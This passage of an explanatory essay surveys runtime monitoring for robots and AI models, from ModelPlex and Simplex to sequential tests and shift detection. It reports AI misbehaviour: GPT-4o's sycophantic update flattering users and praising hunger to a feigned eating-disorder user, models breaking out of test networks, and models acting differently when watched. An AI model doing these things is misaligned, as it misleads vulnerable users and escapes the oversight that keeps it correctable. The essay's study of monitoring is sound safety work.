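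The method works only if the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, and someone has to choose the situations. If the record were divided into "wet" and "dry", encounters on the slippery new polish would count as "dry", where thousands of old successes would outweigh the first few collisions. After ten collisions in ten encounters on the polish, the estimated failure rate for dry floors would still be about 0.04%.

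### Before release or after

A monitor that counts failures can't prevent the first one. This hardly matters for a robot that occasionally bumps into a chair, because the manager can slow it down the next day, but it matters a great deal when one failure is irreversible, such as the release of a dangerous virus. Scale matters too. A chatbot that has ten million conversations a day and fails in one in 10,000 will fail about a thousand times before anyone reads the first day's report, and only a check before release can prevent those failures.

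Certification also settles who is responsible, because the provider has to state what the system is for and somebody has to sign. If the robot's certificate covers "dry indoor floors only" and a manager sends it down a wet corridor, the certificate shows that the manager was responsible for the unapproved use. Refusing permission before release is also easier than withdrawing it later, when people depend on the product. The FAA's decision to leave the MAX in service after the first crash suggests how strong the pressure to keep a product in use can be.

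The first reason to monitor a model after deployment is that it may fail in ways nobody thought to test for. OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking before it appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release, so some surprises are avoidable. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and rarer faults will appear first in real use, because users soon have more conversations with a model than any test includes.

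Kalra and Paddock also argue that if regulators demanded 275 million miles without a fatality before allowing self-driving cars on the road, human drivers would go on causing deaths during the decade or more of testing. Since no feasible amount of test driving can establish whether the cars are safe, they recommend regulations designed from the outset to change as evidence accumulates. This argument is persuasive for cars, because each crash harms a limited number of people and the cars' fatality rate can be compared with that of human drivers, but it is much less persuasive for systems whose worst failure could affect millions.

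Both positions assume that harm starts with release. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects that a sufficiently capable AI could cause serious harm while developers are still building or testing it, for instance by reaching the internet or manipulating a staff member. Checks that begin with the finished product would then come too late. Korzekwa also objects that nobody can yet evaluate a finished system reliably, and the later measurements of evaluation awareness support this.

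The risk of harm before release was largely hypothetical in 2023, but the break-ins during Anthropic's tests have made it concrete. Those tests were part of finding out what the systems could do, so the systems were not really awaiting certification. The AI Act offers limited help because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions.

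Korzekwa accepts that product-safety rules may be useful alongside other rules. One way to extend them is to treat a dangerous test as a use of the model. Two precautions would then apply, and neither requires anyone to predict what the model will do. Before the test begins, someone other than its designers would confirm that the network is closed. Throughout the test, a monitor with authority to end it would watch for outside connections.

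## Methods for checking assumptions during operation

The assumption that a test network is closed is easy to monitor, because a single outside connection disproves it. The delivery robot's assumptions are harder to monitor, because it can't measure a floor's grip without braking, its readings are noisy, and a rise in its failure rate becomes clear only over many encounters. Engineers handle these difficulties with different methods, all of which turn an assumption into a prediction about measurements and raise an alarm when the measurements don't match the prediction.

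### From a proof to a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor from the model that engineers have already proved safe.

1. Write a model of the controller and the physics, and prove that every run of the model that starts safely stays safe.
2. Let x stand for the values of the model's variables at one measurement and x⁺ for their values at the next. Write down the condition that at least one run of the model leads from x to x⁺.
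3. Have a theorem prover simplify this condition until only arithmetic on x and x⁺ remains. This can be slow, but it happens before the system goes into use.
4. While the system runs, put each new pair of measurements into the formula. If the formula is false, the model can't explain what happened, and the system switches to a fallback.

The prover can't complete a proof in step 3 because the measurements aren't available until the system runs. The unproved parts become the formula, and each pair of measurements then completes the proof for that moment of that run.

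For the robot, the formula for braking is

v⁺ ≤ v − bt and 0 ≤ t ≤ T

where t is the time between two readings and T is the longest gap that the model allows. With b = 2 m/s², braking for 0.1 s should cut the speed from 2.0 to at most 1.8 m/s. On the mopped floor the speed falls only to 1.9. No run of the model produces that reading, so the assumption about braking is false. The condition on t checks a different assumption, since a gap longer than T means that the software is running more slowly than the proof allows.

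Mitsch and Platzer's example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9.8, and its controller runs at least every half second. The formula allows an inflow of at most 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 litres per second. It also requires the new level to equal the old level plus the inflow times the elapsed time. If a valve sticks open, the level violates this requirement even though the controller gave a correct command.

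Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the formula has held for every pair of measurements since a safe start, the system is safe at the latest measurement. This covers the run so far, but whether the robot can stop in the next corridor still depends on the floor there.

A monitor built on an assumption stronger than safety requires raises unnecessary alarms. The robot needs to brake at only 1.33 m/s² to stop within 2 m, so after 0.1 s of braking any speed up to about 1.87 m/s is low enough. A reading of 1.85 m/s would contradict the original model without indicating danger. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives another example, a proof that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. To keep the proof simple, the model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Any real ball violates the resulting monitor immediately, although a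 ball that loses speed stays lower and is safe.

Noise makes the threshold harder to set. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to uncertain sensors and to commands that don't have their full effect, as when wheels slip. Suppose each of the robot's speed readings can be wrong by up to 0.02 m/s. Readings of 2.00 and 1.90 m/s could then come from true speeds of 2.02 and 1.88 m/s. That is a drop of 0.14 m/s in 0.1 s, which is just sufficient, so the monitor has to accept the pair. After about a quarter of a second of braking, the difference in speed between a wet floor and an adequate one is large enough to detect despite these errors.

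The formula also has to run on a processor that rounds numbers. Mitsch and Platzer replace each number with two rounded numbers that enclose it, so rounding can cause an unnecessary alarm but can't hide a violation. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to turn verified models into executable controllers and monitors, which they evaluated on ordinary robot hardware.

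### Why an alarm can come too late

Suppose the robot brakes on the wet floor for the first time because an obstacle is 2 m ahead. It travels 0.5 m while its software reacts. It then brakes for 0.1 s, covers almost 0.2 m, and gets the reading of 1.9 m/s. The obstacle is now about 1.3 m away, and the robot needs 1.8 m to stop. The alarm is correct but can't prevent the collision, because a fallback could only brake, and the robot is already braking.

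Ordinary software can often check the critical property directly, stop when it fails, and try something else. Mitsch and Platzer point out that this can't work for a physical system, because nobody can undo a collision.

The robot also brakes when nothing is in its way, for example at corners and doors. If it brakes for a corner on the wet floor, it gets the same reading while there is still time to act on it. It can then keep braking to its fallback speed of 1 m/s, at which it needs only 0.75 m to stop. Even if an obstacle came into range at the moment of the alarm, the robot would stop after 1.8 m, because it would already be braking and would lose no time reacting.

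There are no such occasions in a long straight corridor, so engineers could make the robot brake briefly as a test. With the noisy sensor, it might brake for a quarter of a second every 5 m, which would make deliveries about 4% slower. The robot could still travel up to 5 m along a newly wet floor before the next test, and an obstacle in that stretch would be as dangerous as before. More frequent tests would shorten the stretch but slow the robot further.

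Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, build testing of this kind into a system that learns how to act. The system starts with several candidate models of its surroundings and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. When measurements contradict a model, the system drops it, which leaves more actions available. One version favours actions likely to rule models out. With one model for dry floors and one for wet, the robot would start at 1.77 m/s, which is safe on both. It would brake briefly, find that it slows at 2 m/s², drop the wet-floor model and speed up to 2 m/s. This works well if the surroundings stay the same. If the floor could change from dry to wet at the next door, the robot would have to restore the dropped model regularly and test again.

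### Untrusted controllers and trusted fallbacks

Simplex is a control design that combines a capable but unverified controller, a monitor, and a simple, verified fallback controller. The capable controller runs the system unless the monitor detects a problem, in which case the fallback takes over. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models. Their paper is a research agenda, so it gives reasons for the design but no measurements of how well it works with such models.

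The attraction is that nobody has to understand the capable controller. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) explains how a ModelPlex formula can check a controller, possibly a neural network, as a black box. In a simple example, a car at position p chooses a velocity v⁺ and keeps it for up to T seconds. The main condition is

p + Tv⁺ > 0

so the car must not reach position 0 before its next decision. If p is 3 m and T is 0.5 s, the monitor accepts a velocity of −5 m/s, which would take the car to 0.5 m, and rejects −7 m/s, which would take it to −0.5 m. The monitor also checks that the controller has changed nothing it shouldn't, such as the recorded position.

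Bad commands are much easier to handle than false assumptions about the world. Mitsch and Platzer prove a recovery theorem for each case. A monitor can discard a bad command before it reaches the motors and substitute the fallback's command, after which the original safety proof applies. A false assumption shows up only in its physical effects, so the system can't detect the violation until a later measurement, but the theorem for that case requires the fallback to take over when the violation starts. On the wet floor, the robot would have to begin its fallback before getting the reading that shows the fallback is needed.

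Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor. Engineers state how far the real system could deviate from the model, and the monitor checks whether the worst deviation within that bound could make the system unsafe before the next decision. If so, the fallback takes over early. Suppose the engineers state that no floor will reduce the robot's braking below 1 m/s². Because the robot's sensor reaches only 2 m, the monitor would limit the robot to 1.77 m/s everywhere, the same limit a cautious engineer would have set from the start. A robot with a longer-range sensor would benefit more, since it could go faster whenever the corridor ahead was clear.

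A guarantee requires some limit on the deviation. Without a limit, ModelPlex still detects disagreement at each measurement and starts the fallback as soon as possible, but Mitsch and Platzer describe this as only best effort. The limit is itself an assumption about the environment, and ice would violate it.

ModelPlex and Simplex work well together. Platzer describes ModelPlex monitors as working like those in Simplex, except that ModelPlex monitors come with proofs of correctness and check the physics as well as the controller. A designer who used Simplex only to check commands would miss the wet floor, because "2 m/s" is an acceptable command in the model.

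### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Readings often don't show conclusively whether an assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) replaces true-or-false checks with estimates of the probability that an assumption holds.

1. Verify the system, and list the assumptions that together are sufficient for safety.
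2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates, from the readings so far, the probability that the assumption holds. Calibrate it on past runs.
3. Combine the estimates into one number, using a rule that matches the way the proof combines the assumptions.

If a proof needs every assumption to hold and the assumptions are independent, the combined confidence is the product of their probabilities. Suppose a robot's monitors assign a probability of 0.95 each to sufficient grip, a working obstacle sensor and a fast enough reaction. The combined confidence is 0.95³, or about 0.86. If the designers have set the robot to slow down when combined confidence falls below 0.9, it will slow down even though each assumption is above that threshold on its own.

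Multiplying the probabilities of the assumptions, which assumes they are independent, is fairly safe while confidence is high but unreliable once it has fallen. If three assumptions each have a probability of 0.95, the chance that all three hold is between 0.85 and 0.95, however they are related. If each has a probability of 0.6, the product is about 0.22, but the true chance could be anything from 0 to 0.6.

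Ruchkin and colleagues warn that treating assumptions as independent may not be cautious when violations share a cause. This is right for redundant parts. Suppose a robot needs only one of its two sensors, and each works with probability 0.95. If their failures are independent, at least one works with probability 0.9975, but if they fail only when steam blinds both at once, that probability is 0.95. When all the assumptions have to hold, a shared cause has the opposite effect. If two assumptions each hold 95% of the time and always fail together, both hold 95% of the time. Multiplying their probabilities gives only about 90%, which errs on the cautious side.

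The method has two case studies, both with neural-network controllers. In the first, a simulated car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gather enough speed to climb another. It counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. The assumptions concern the hill's steepness and the combination of starting position and sensor error. In the second, an underwater vehicle in a detailed simulator follows a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 m from it for the next 30 seconds. The assumptions concern the vehicle's position and heading, and whether it responds to steering as the model predicts. In each run, a fin had a 33% chance of getting stuck, which would make the steering assumption false.

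The table gives each monitor's AUROC for telling safe outcomes from unsafe ones, where guessing would again score 0.5. It also gives the calibration error, the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes.

| Monitor | Car: AUROC | Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: AUROC | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or current state only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
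| Agreement with the model only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian combination of both | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The last two rows use methods that learn from records of both monitors running together. The Bayesian method clearly helped with the underwater vehicle, but for the car, neither method separated safe from unsafe moments better than the plain product did. Multiplication has the practical advantage of letting separate teams build and calibrate the monitors.

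The assumptions were well chosen, since when they failed, the car reached the top in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed within its limits in only 6%. The combined confidence was less dependable. In both studies, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points at the confidence level where it was least accurate. Recalibrating with a heavier penalty for overconfidence fixed this for the underwater vehicle but barely helped for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest treating such confidence as an early warning instead of a final verdict, which seems right. Their proven error bounds cover only two assumptions, so they don't yet apply to the underwater vehicle, which has three.

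Confidence also goes out of date between measurements. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) consider systems whose true state the monitor can't observe. They learn a range for each probability instead of a single value, and the monitor reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. Suppose that each 5 m stretch of corridor has between a 1% and a 5% chance of taking the robot from dry floor onto wet, and that the floor then stays wet. Ten stretches after a brake test on dry floor, the chance that the robot is on wet floor is between 10% and 40%. The monitor would report 40%, which would be a good reason to repeat the brake test.

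### Tests that can be read at any time

A single reading can disprove a claim that something always happens, but disproving a claim about a rate takes more than one. Suppose the engineers state that at most 1% of the robot's brake tests show a deceleration below 1.33 m/s², and call each such result a failure. The building manager wants to watch the results as they come in and act as soon as they look bad. Ordinary statistical tests aren't suited to this, because each repeated test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the manager ran a separate test on each day's results, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 working days would be 64%.

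An evidence process solves the problem. It is a running score M that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the claim is true, then at every step the expected next value of M, given everything observed so far, is at most its current value. M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim at odds that are fair or worse. Such a gambler may get lucky but can't expect to profit. Ville's inequality puts a limit on the luck. If the claim is true, then for any α between 0 and 1

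P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. If the chance of reaching it were greater than α, the gambler's expected money would be greater than α × 1/α = 1, the starting amount. The inequality covers the whole future, so the manager can look at the score after every result and stop whenever it seems sensible.

For the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, let each result multiply M by

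1 + λ(y − 0.01)

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 4, a failure multiplies the evidence by 4.96 and a success multiplies it by 0.96. If exactly 1% of tests fail, the average factor is 0.01 × 4.96 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1, as it should be. An alarm at M = 100 then has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

Three failures in a row raise M to 122 and set off the alarm at once, as do four failures with up to 44 successes among them. If the true failure rate is 5%, the logarithm of M grows by an average of

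0.05 × ln 4.96 + 0.95 × ln 0.96 ≈ 0.041

per test. The alarm requires ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so it takes about 112 tests. The true average is somewhat higher, because the last failure usually carries the score past 100. With a brake test every 5 m, 112 tests take just under five minutes. The results don't have to be independent, as they did for the rule based on failure-free trials. It is enough that each test, given everything before it, has at most a 1% chance of failing.

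The choice of bet affects the delay considerably, though not the limit on false alarms.

| True failure rate | Tests until the alarm, bet of 1 | Tests until the alarm, bet of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 1,180 | Often never, since the evidence tends to shrink |
| 5% | About 185 | About 112 |
| 20% | About 36 | About 16 |

A bet of 4 is close to ideal for a failure rate of 5%. If the failure rate is below about 2.5%, this bet loses more on successes than it gains on failures. Nobody knows the true rate in advance, so practical monitors adjust the bet as results arrive. This is allowed as long as each bet depends only on earlier results.

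A long run of successes also delays the alarm. After 200 successes in a row, M has fallen to about 0.0003, and if the failure rate then rises to 5%, the alarm takes about 310 more tests to sound. Restarting M at 1 every morning avoids this delay, but the 1% limit then applies to each day separately. To keep the limit at 1% over 100 days, the manager could allow 0.01% per day. The alarm would then sound at M = 10,000, which takes about 223 tests at a 5% failure rate.

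### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an evidence process to check a safety argument for systems with random disturbances. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state of the system a non-negative number. The number is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average it doesn't rise as the system runs. If these conditions hold, Ville's inequality applies to B as well, so a system that starts where B is 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

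When engineers train a neural network to serve as B, the condition on its average may fail in states missing from the training data or after the environment changes. The monitor tests that condition. At each step, it multiplies the evidence by 1 + λΔB, where λ is the bet and ΔB is the change in B. It raises the bet when B has recently been rising and sets it to zero when B has been falling. The monitor must observe the system's state at every step, but it needs no model of the physics.

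Cao and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting points, with a 5% limit on false alarms. When the certificate was valid, no starting point produced alarms in more than 0.9% of runs. They also tested two invalid certificates, one made false by an added disturbance and one that was wrong from the beginning. With these, about 80% of starting points produced alarms in more than 5% of runs. With a simpler monitor that only compared B with its starting value, 18% of starting points did so in one system and 24% in the other.

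A system can remain safe even when its certificate is invalid. In the system with the added disturbance, the monitor correctly raised an alarm about the certificate in 47% of runs, but no run became unsafe. Stopping the system at each alarm would have cut short nearly half the runs without preventing any harm.

The most realistic test used a robot arm controlled by a model that takes in images and instructions and outputs movements. In 180 runs, Cao and colleagues introduced faults such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left its permitted workspace. When the alarm sounded, the arm stopped and locked its brakes. The results depended heavily on the alarm threshold.

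| Alarm threshold | Proved limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 46.1% |
| Strict at first, then falling to the standard level | 10% | 36.1% |
| Standard, the same throughout | 10% | 22.2% |
| Low at first, then rising to the standard level | 27% | 10.6% |

The best result therefore has a much weaker guarantee against false alarms, although none occurred in the runs without faults. A low threshold makes sense for a robot arm, where an unnecessary stop wastes a few minutes, but it would be harder to justify for an aircraft.

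In some of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence. Stopping the arm also doesn't help it complete its task. Only 6.7% of the faulty runs completed their task without the monitor, and 5.6% did with it. After the researchers used the recorded runs to correct the arm's commands, 56% completed the task and 0.6% were unsafe.

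### Tracking a deployed model's errors

The engineers want to know whether the robot's floor classifier makes more mistakes than it did before release. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas addressed this problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). They argue that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts and let people check the results continuously. Their method uses labelled data from before release to set an upper limit on the old error rate, and keeps updating a lower limit on the new one. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit stays valid however often someone checks it, for the same reason that an evidence process does.

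Suppose the classifier was wrong about 14% of 1,000 floors in the old building. Its true error rate there could plausibly have been as high as 16.2%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm only if there is convincing evidence that the error rate is above 21.2%. If more floors are shiny but shiny floors are as slippery as before, the error rate is 25%. That is only slightly above the threshold, so an evidence process with the best possible bet and a 2.5% limit on false alarms would need nearly 900 labelled floors. In the building with the new polish, where the error rate is 40%, about 40 would be enough. If more floors are wet but wet floors look the same as before, the error rate falls to 12%, and the monitor correctly raises no alarm even though the pictures have changed a great deal.

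The method also works when labels arrive late, but the wait adds to the delay. If an inspector tests the grip of 20 floors a week, 40 labels take two weeks and 900 take most of a year. The labelled cases must also be representative. Testing only floors on which the robot has slipped will make the measured error rate far too high, and testing only floors that the classifier called slippery will miss the dangerous ones that it called safe.

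WATCH, a method that Drew Prinster and colleagues published in 2025, adapts to mild changes in the inputs and tests for other changes. It ranks each new labelled error among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a monitor can bet that the ranks will be uneven. When the mix of inputs has changed, WATCH reweights the earlier cases to match. In the new building, where the share of shiny floors has risen from 30% to 60%, each earlier case on a shiny floor would count twice and each one on a dull floor 0.57 times. If the ranks are still uneven after reweighting, either the relation between a floor's look and its grip has changed or the new floors are too different for weighting to work. The limit on false alarms depends on accurate weights, which the monitor has to estimate.

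Without labels, a monitor can track only a substitute for the error. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Salim Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a second model to predict where the first will be wrong, then applying a sequential test to those predictions. This avoids the wait for labels but assumes that the second model continues to predict the first one's mistakes well. The new polish would break that assumption too, since no monitor can distinguish between two buildings that produce the same pictures.

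The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Assumption checked | Data needed | Promise on false alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelPlex, check of the physics | Measured changes fit the verified model | Successive readings of the model's variables | No limit on the rate; noise and over-strong assumptions cause more | One interval between readings, but grip shows only while the robot brakes |
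| Simplex, check of commands | Each command is within verified limits | The command and the current state | No limit on the rate; may reject safe commands | None, since the check comes before the command takes effect |
| Confidence composition | All the listed assumptions probably hold | Recent readings, and past runs with known outcomes for calibration | None; proved limits on calibration error for two assumptions | Varies with the monitors; the model checks used the last four to six readings |
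| Sequential test of a failure rate | At most 1% of trials fail | The result of every trial | At most 1%, however long it runs | About 112 trials if the true rate is 5% |
| Sequential test of a barrier certificate | B does not rise on average | The system's state at every step | At most the chosen level per run with the standard threshold | Depends on how fast B rises; missed some failures within 39 steps |
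| Error tracking with labels | The error rate has not risen by more than a tolerance | Representative labels, possibly late | At most the chosen level, however long it runs | The wait for labels, plus about 40 to 900 labelled floors in the example |
| WATCH | The relation between input and outcome has not changed | Labels and inputs | At most the chosen level if the weights are accurate | The wait for labels, plus longer for smaller changes |
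| Error tracking without labels | The predicted error rate has not risen | Inputs, and a second model trained on old errors | Depends on how well the second model predicts errors | No wait for labels, but may never detect a change that leaves the inputs the same |

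## What monitoring misses, and how it combines with earlier verification

Every method for checking assumptions measures something that an engineer chose beforehand, but users can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI learned of one such fault from users within a weekend.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The update combined several changes, including one that rewarded the model in training for replies like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Automated tests of the combined update mostly looked good, and a trial with a small number of users went well. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test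 and trial results and released it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it wrote lines in praise of hunger. By Sunday, users' reactions and OpenAI's internal data had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

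OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, an explanation that *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces. OpenAI's fuller account adds that the changes together had probably weakened the main training reward, which had kept sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems. No one had explicitly asked the hands-on testers to look for it either.

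Another weakness of the user trial was that such trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please raters will do well on that measure, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was better.

Monitoring after release let OpenAI find and reverse within days a fault that its tests had missed. But all users had the faulty model in the meantime, and monitoring worked largely because the fault was obvious to ordinary users. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice might have stayed in use for months.

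### What practitioners find difficult

Rao and colleagues collected experience of this kind for NIST. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a NIST consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted statements from the participants and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring and a long list of obstacles.

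| Category | Question | An obstacle that practitioners or papers named |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers for comparison are late, expensive or missing |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Are the outputs clear and useful to people? | Most users ignore requests for feedback, and those who answer tend to be unhappy |
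| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Many organisations don't track breaches of their own terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any one case |

Some obstacles apply to all six. There are no accepted standards for what to measure, and companies have little incentive to share incidents. Monitoring is expensive, can invade users' privacy, and needs experts who are hard to hire. Human reviewers also struggle to keep up as a system gains users.

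Sycophancy belongs under human factors, which made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the published extracts. Security made up relatively more of the papers. These counts depend on who attended and which papers the reviewers found, so they don't rank the obstacles by importance. Still, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in 136 publications. Researchers had paid far more attention to performance and drift than to responsible use, and had often overlooked the difficulties practitioners face.

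### The monitor's own assumptions

A monitor can meet its specification and still do harm. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an example from American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor that checked for faults in a data link between the aircraft's instruments was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign of bad data. But the aircraft had stalled and was actually rolling that fast. The monitor reset the link, and the cockpit displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

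*CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical framework for monitoring AI risk, states such assumptions explicitly. Its numerical guarantees about detecting and containing a new risk assume, among other things, that the risk grows at a bounded rate and that detection is responsive. The paper warns that both conditions depend on the deployment, and that engineers need evidence for them before relying on the numbers.

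A monitor can rely on fewer and simpler assumptions than the system it watches, which helps when somebody checks them. The delivery robot's brake test depends mainly on an accurate speed reading, which engineers can compare with film from a wall camera. On Flight 903, the limit of 40 degrees per second was reasonable for normal flight, but it failed in the kind of emergency for which the aircraft needed its instruments.

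A harder problem arises when an assumption fails without changing the monitor's measurements. If the robot's sensor can't detect glass, a closed glass door produces the same readings as an empty corridor until the robot touches it. Skurka and colleagues note that even an ideal monitor, which makes the best possible use of its observations, can misjudge the risk for this reason.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a version of this for mobile networks, where a monitor may rely on reports from phones that an attacker controls. With enough phones, the attacker can make a safe and an unsafe sequence of events produce identical measurements. No monitor that uses only those measurements can then tell the two sequences apart, however much computing power it has. The attacker doesn't need to forge reports, because a phone can create a real load on the network and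 report it truthfully.

But whether a failure leaves a trace depends on what one measures. The next brake test reveals the slippery polish that the robot's pictures miss, and an ultrasonic sensor would detect the glass door. Al-Eryani likewise finds that the attacker's phones no longer matter if trusted measurements inside the network are enough to determine whether it is safe. If no suitable measurement exists, designers have to allow for the failure in advance, for instance by making the robot slow and soft enough to hit a door harmlessly.

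### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late to prevent the failure. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with simulated robot arms whose controllers turn images and instructions into movements. They saved the complete state of each run every few steps. When a run failed, they restarted it many times from the saved states, with small random disturbances, to find the last point from which the arm could still succeed about half the time.

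In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had such a point if the arm carried on as before. The number rose to 34 when the arm could also use a scripted recovery, in which it froze, released the object if necessary, pulled back and tried again. Neither method could rescue the other 32 from the first saved state.

When the only option was to carry on, every real monitor raised its alarm too late in more than half of the cases that had both an alarm and a point where recovery was still possible. An alarm was late if it came after the last such point. Alarms at random times were also late in about 73% of recoverable failures for one of the two controllers. The chance of recovery often ended so early that almost any monitor would have missed it.

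One remedy is for the monitor to predict further ahead. In the simulated driving tests of *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), monitors that predicted one or two steps ahead reacted too late. Predicting four steps ahead gave the best compromise, although the monitor then rejected 8% of acceptable actions, up from 1% with one step.

Another option is to improve the fallback, as the rise from 14 to 34 recoverable failures suggests. But when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied the same scripted recovery to a deliberately weakened controller, the number of recoverable failures fell from 50 of 51 to 43. Engineers therefore have to test a fallback with the system it is meant to rescue.

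Neither remedy helps once irreversible harm has begun. If someone copies a model's parameters to the open internet, no fallback can retrieve them. For such harms, the check has to come before the action, as when a DNA synthesis machine screens a requested sequence before making it.

### Too few failures, too many alarms

Suppose the delivery robot hits something once in 20,000 encounters and has 100 encounters a day. It will collide with something about every 200 days, so if the rate doubled, the manager might not notice for years. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety for robots and vehicles, recommends also recording near misses, unexpected stops, repeated attempts and corrections by people. If the robot stops within 10 cm of an obstacle fifty times for every collision, the manager will have a near miss to record about every four days. The manager would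 then probably notice a doubling within a few months.

This works only for failures that have near misses. Hitting a closed glass door has none, because the robot either hits the door or doesn't go that way. The survey also warns that a lack of recorded harm may be due to limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reports or luck.

A monitor for rare failures will also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor that flags 99% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the rest will correctly flag 990 a day and wrongly flag about 100,000. Reviewers who find one real case in a hundred will soon stop reading carefully.

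A second, more thorough check can help. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, the reviewers receive about 940 real cases and 2,000 false ones, so nearly one in three is real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how much each one wastes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this for a monitor that stops the arm and resets it. In one setting, 137 of every 1,000 attempts failed by running out of time. A perfect monitor that stopped each of these at once would save running time equivalent to about 0.23 of a reset per failure, or 31 resets in total. A false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, since the arm has to start again. About 25 false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, or 2.9%, would therefore cancel the savings.

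The real monitors did much worse. One raised an alarm in 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, which left little time to save. It would therefore have saved time overall only if it raised false alarms in less than about 1% of successful attempts. The researchers had set its threshold for 5%, and the actual rate on new attempts was 7.25%, so using the monitor would have lost more time than it saved.

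These figures come from tasks in which failure wastes time but causes no damage. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to ten resets, and an immediate stop prevented it. By the same formula, a monitor that caught every failure would be worthwhile even if it interrupted up to about 57% of successful attempts. A false-alarm rate far too high for a robot stacking bowls could therefore be reasonable for one working near a person. The extra time also depends on the response to an alarm, and it fell by a factor of between 3 and 13 when the same alarms triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset.

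### Shared errors and the regress of monitors

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, and a monitor that reads another model's reasoning can accept the same false premise, as Anthropic found with the transcript of one of its break-ins. Even conventional programs written by separate teams do not fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails, the input was probably hard and the other program is more likely to fail too.

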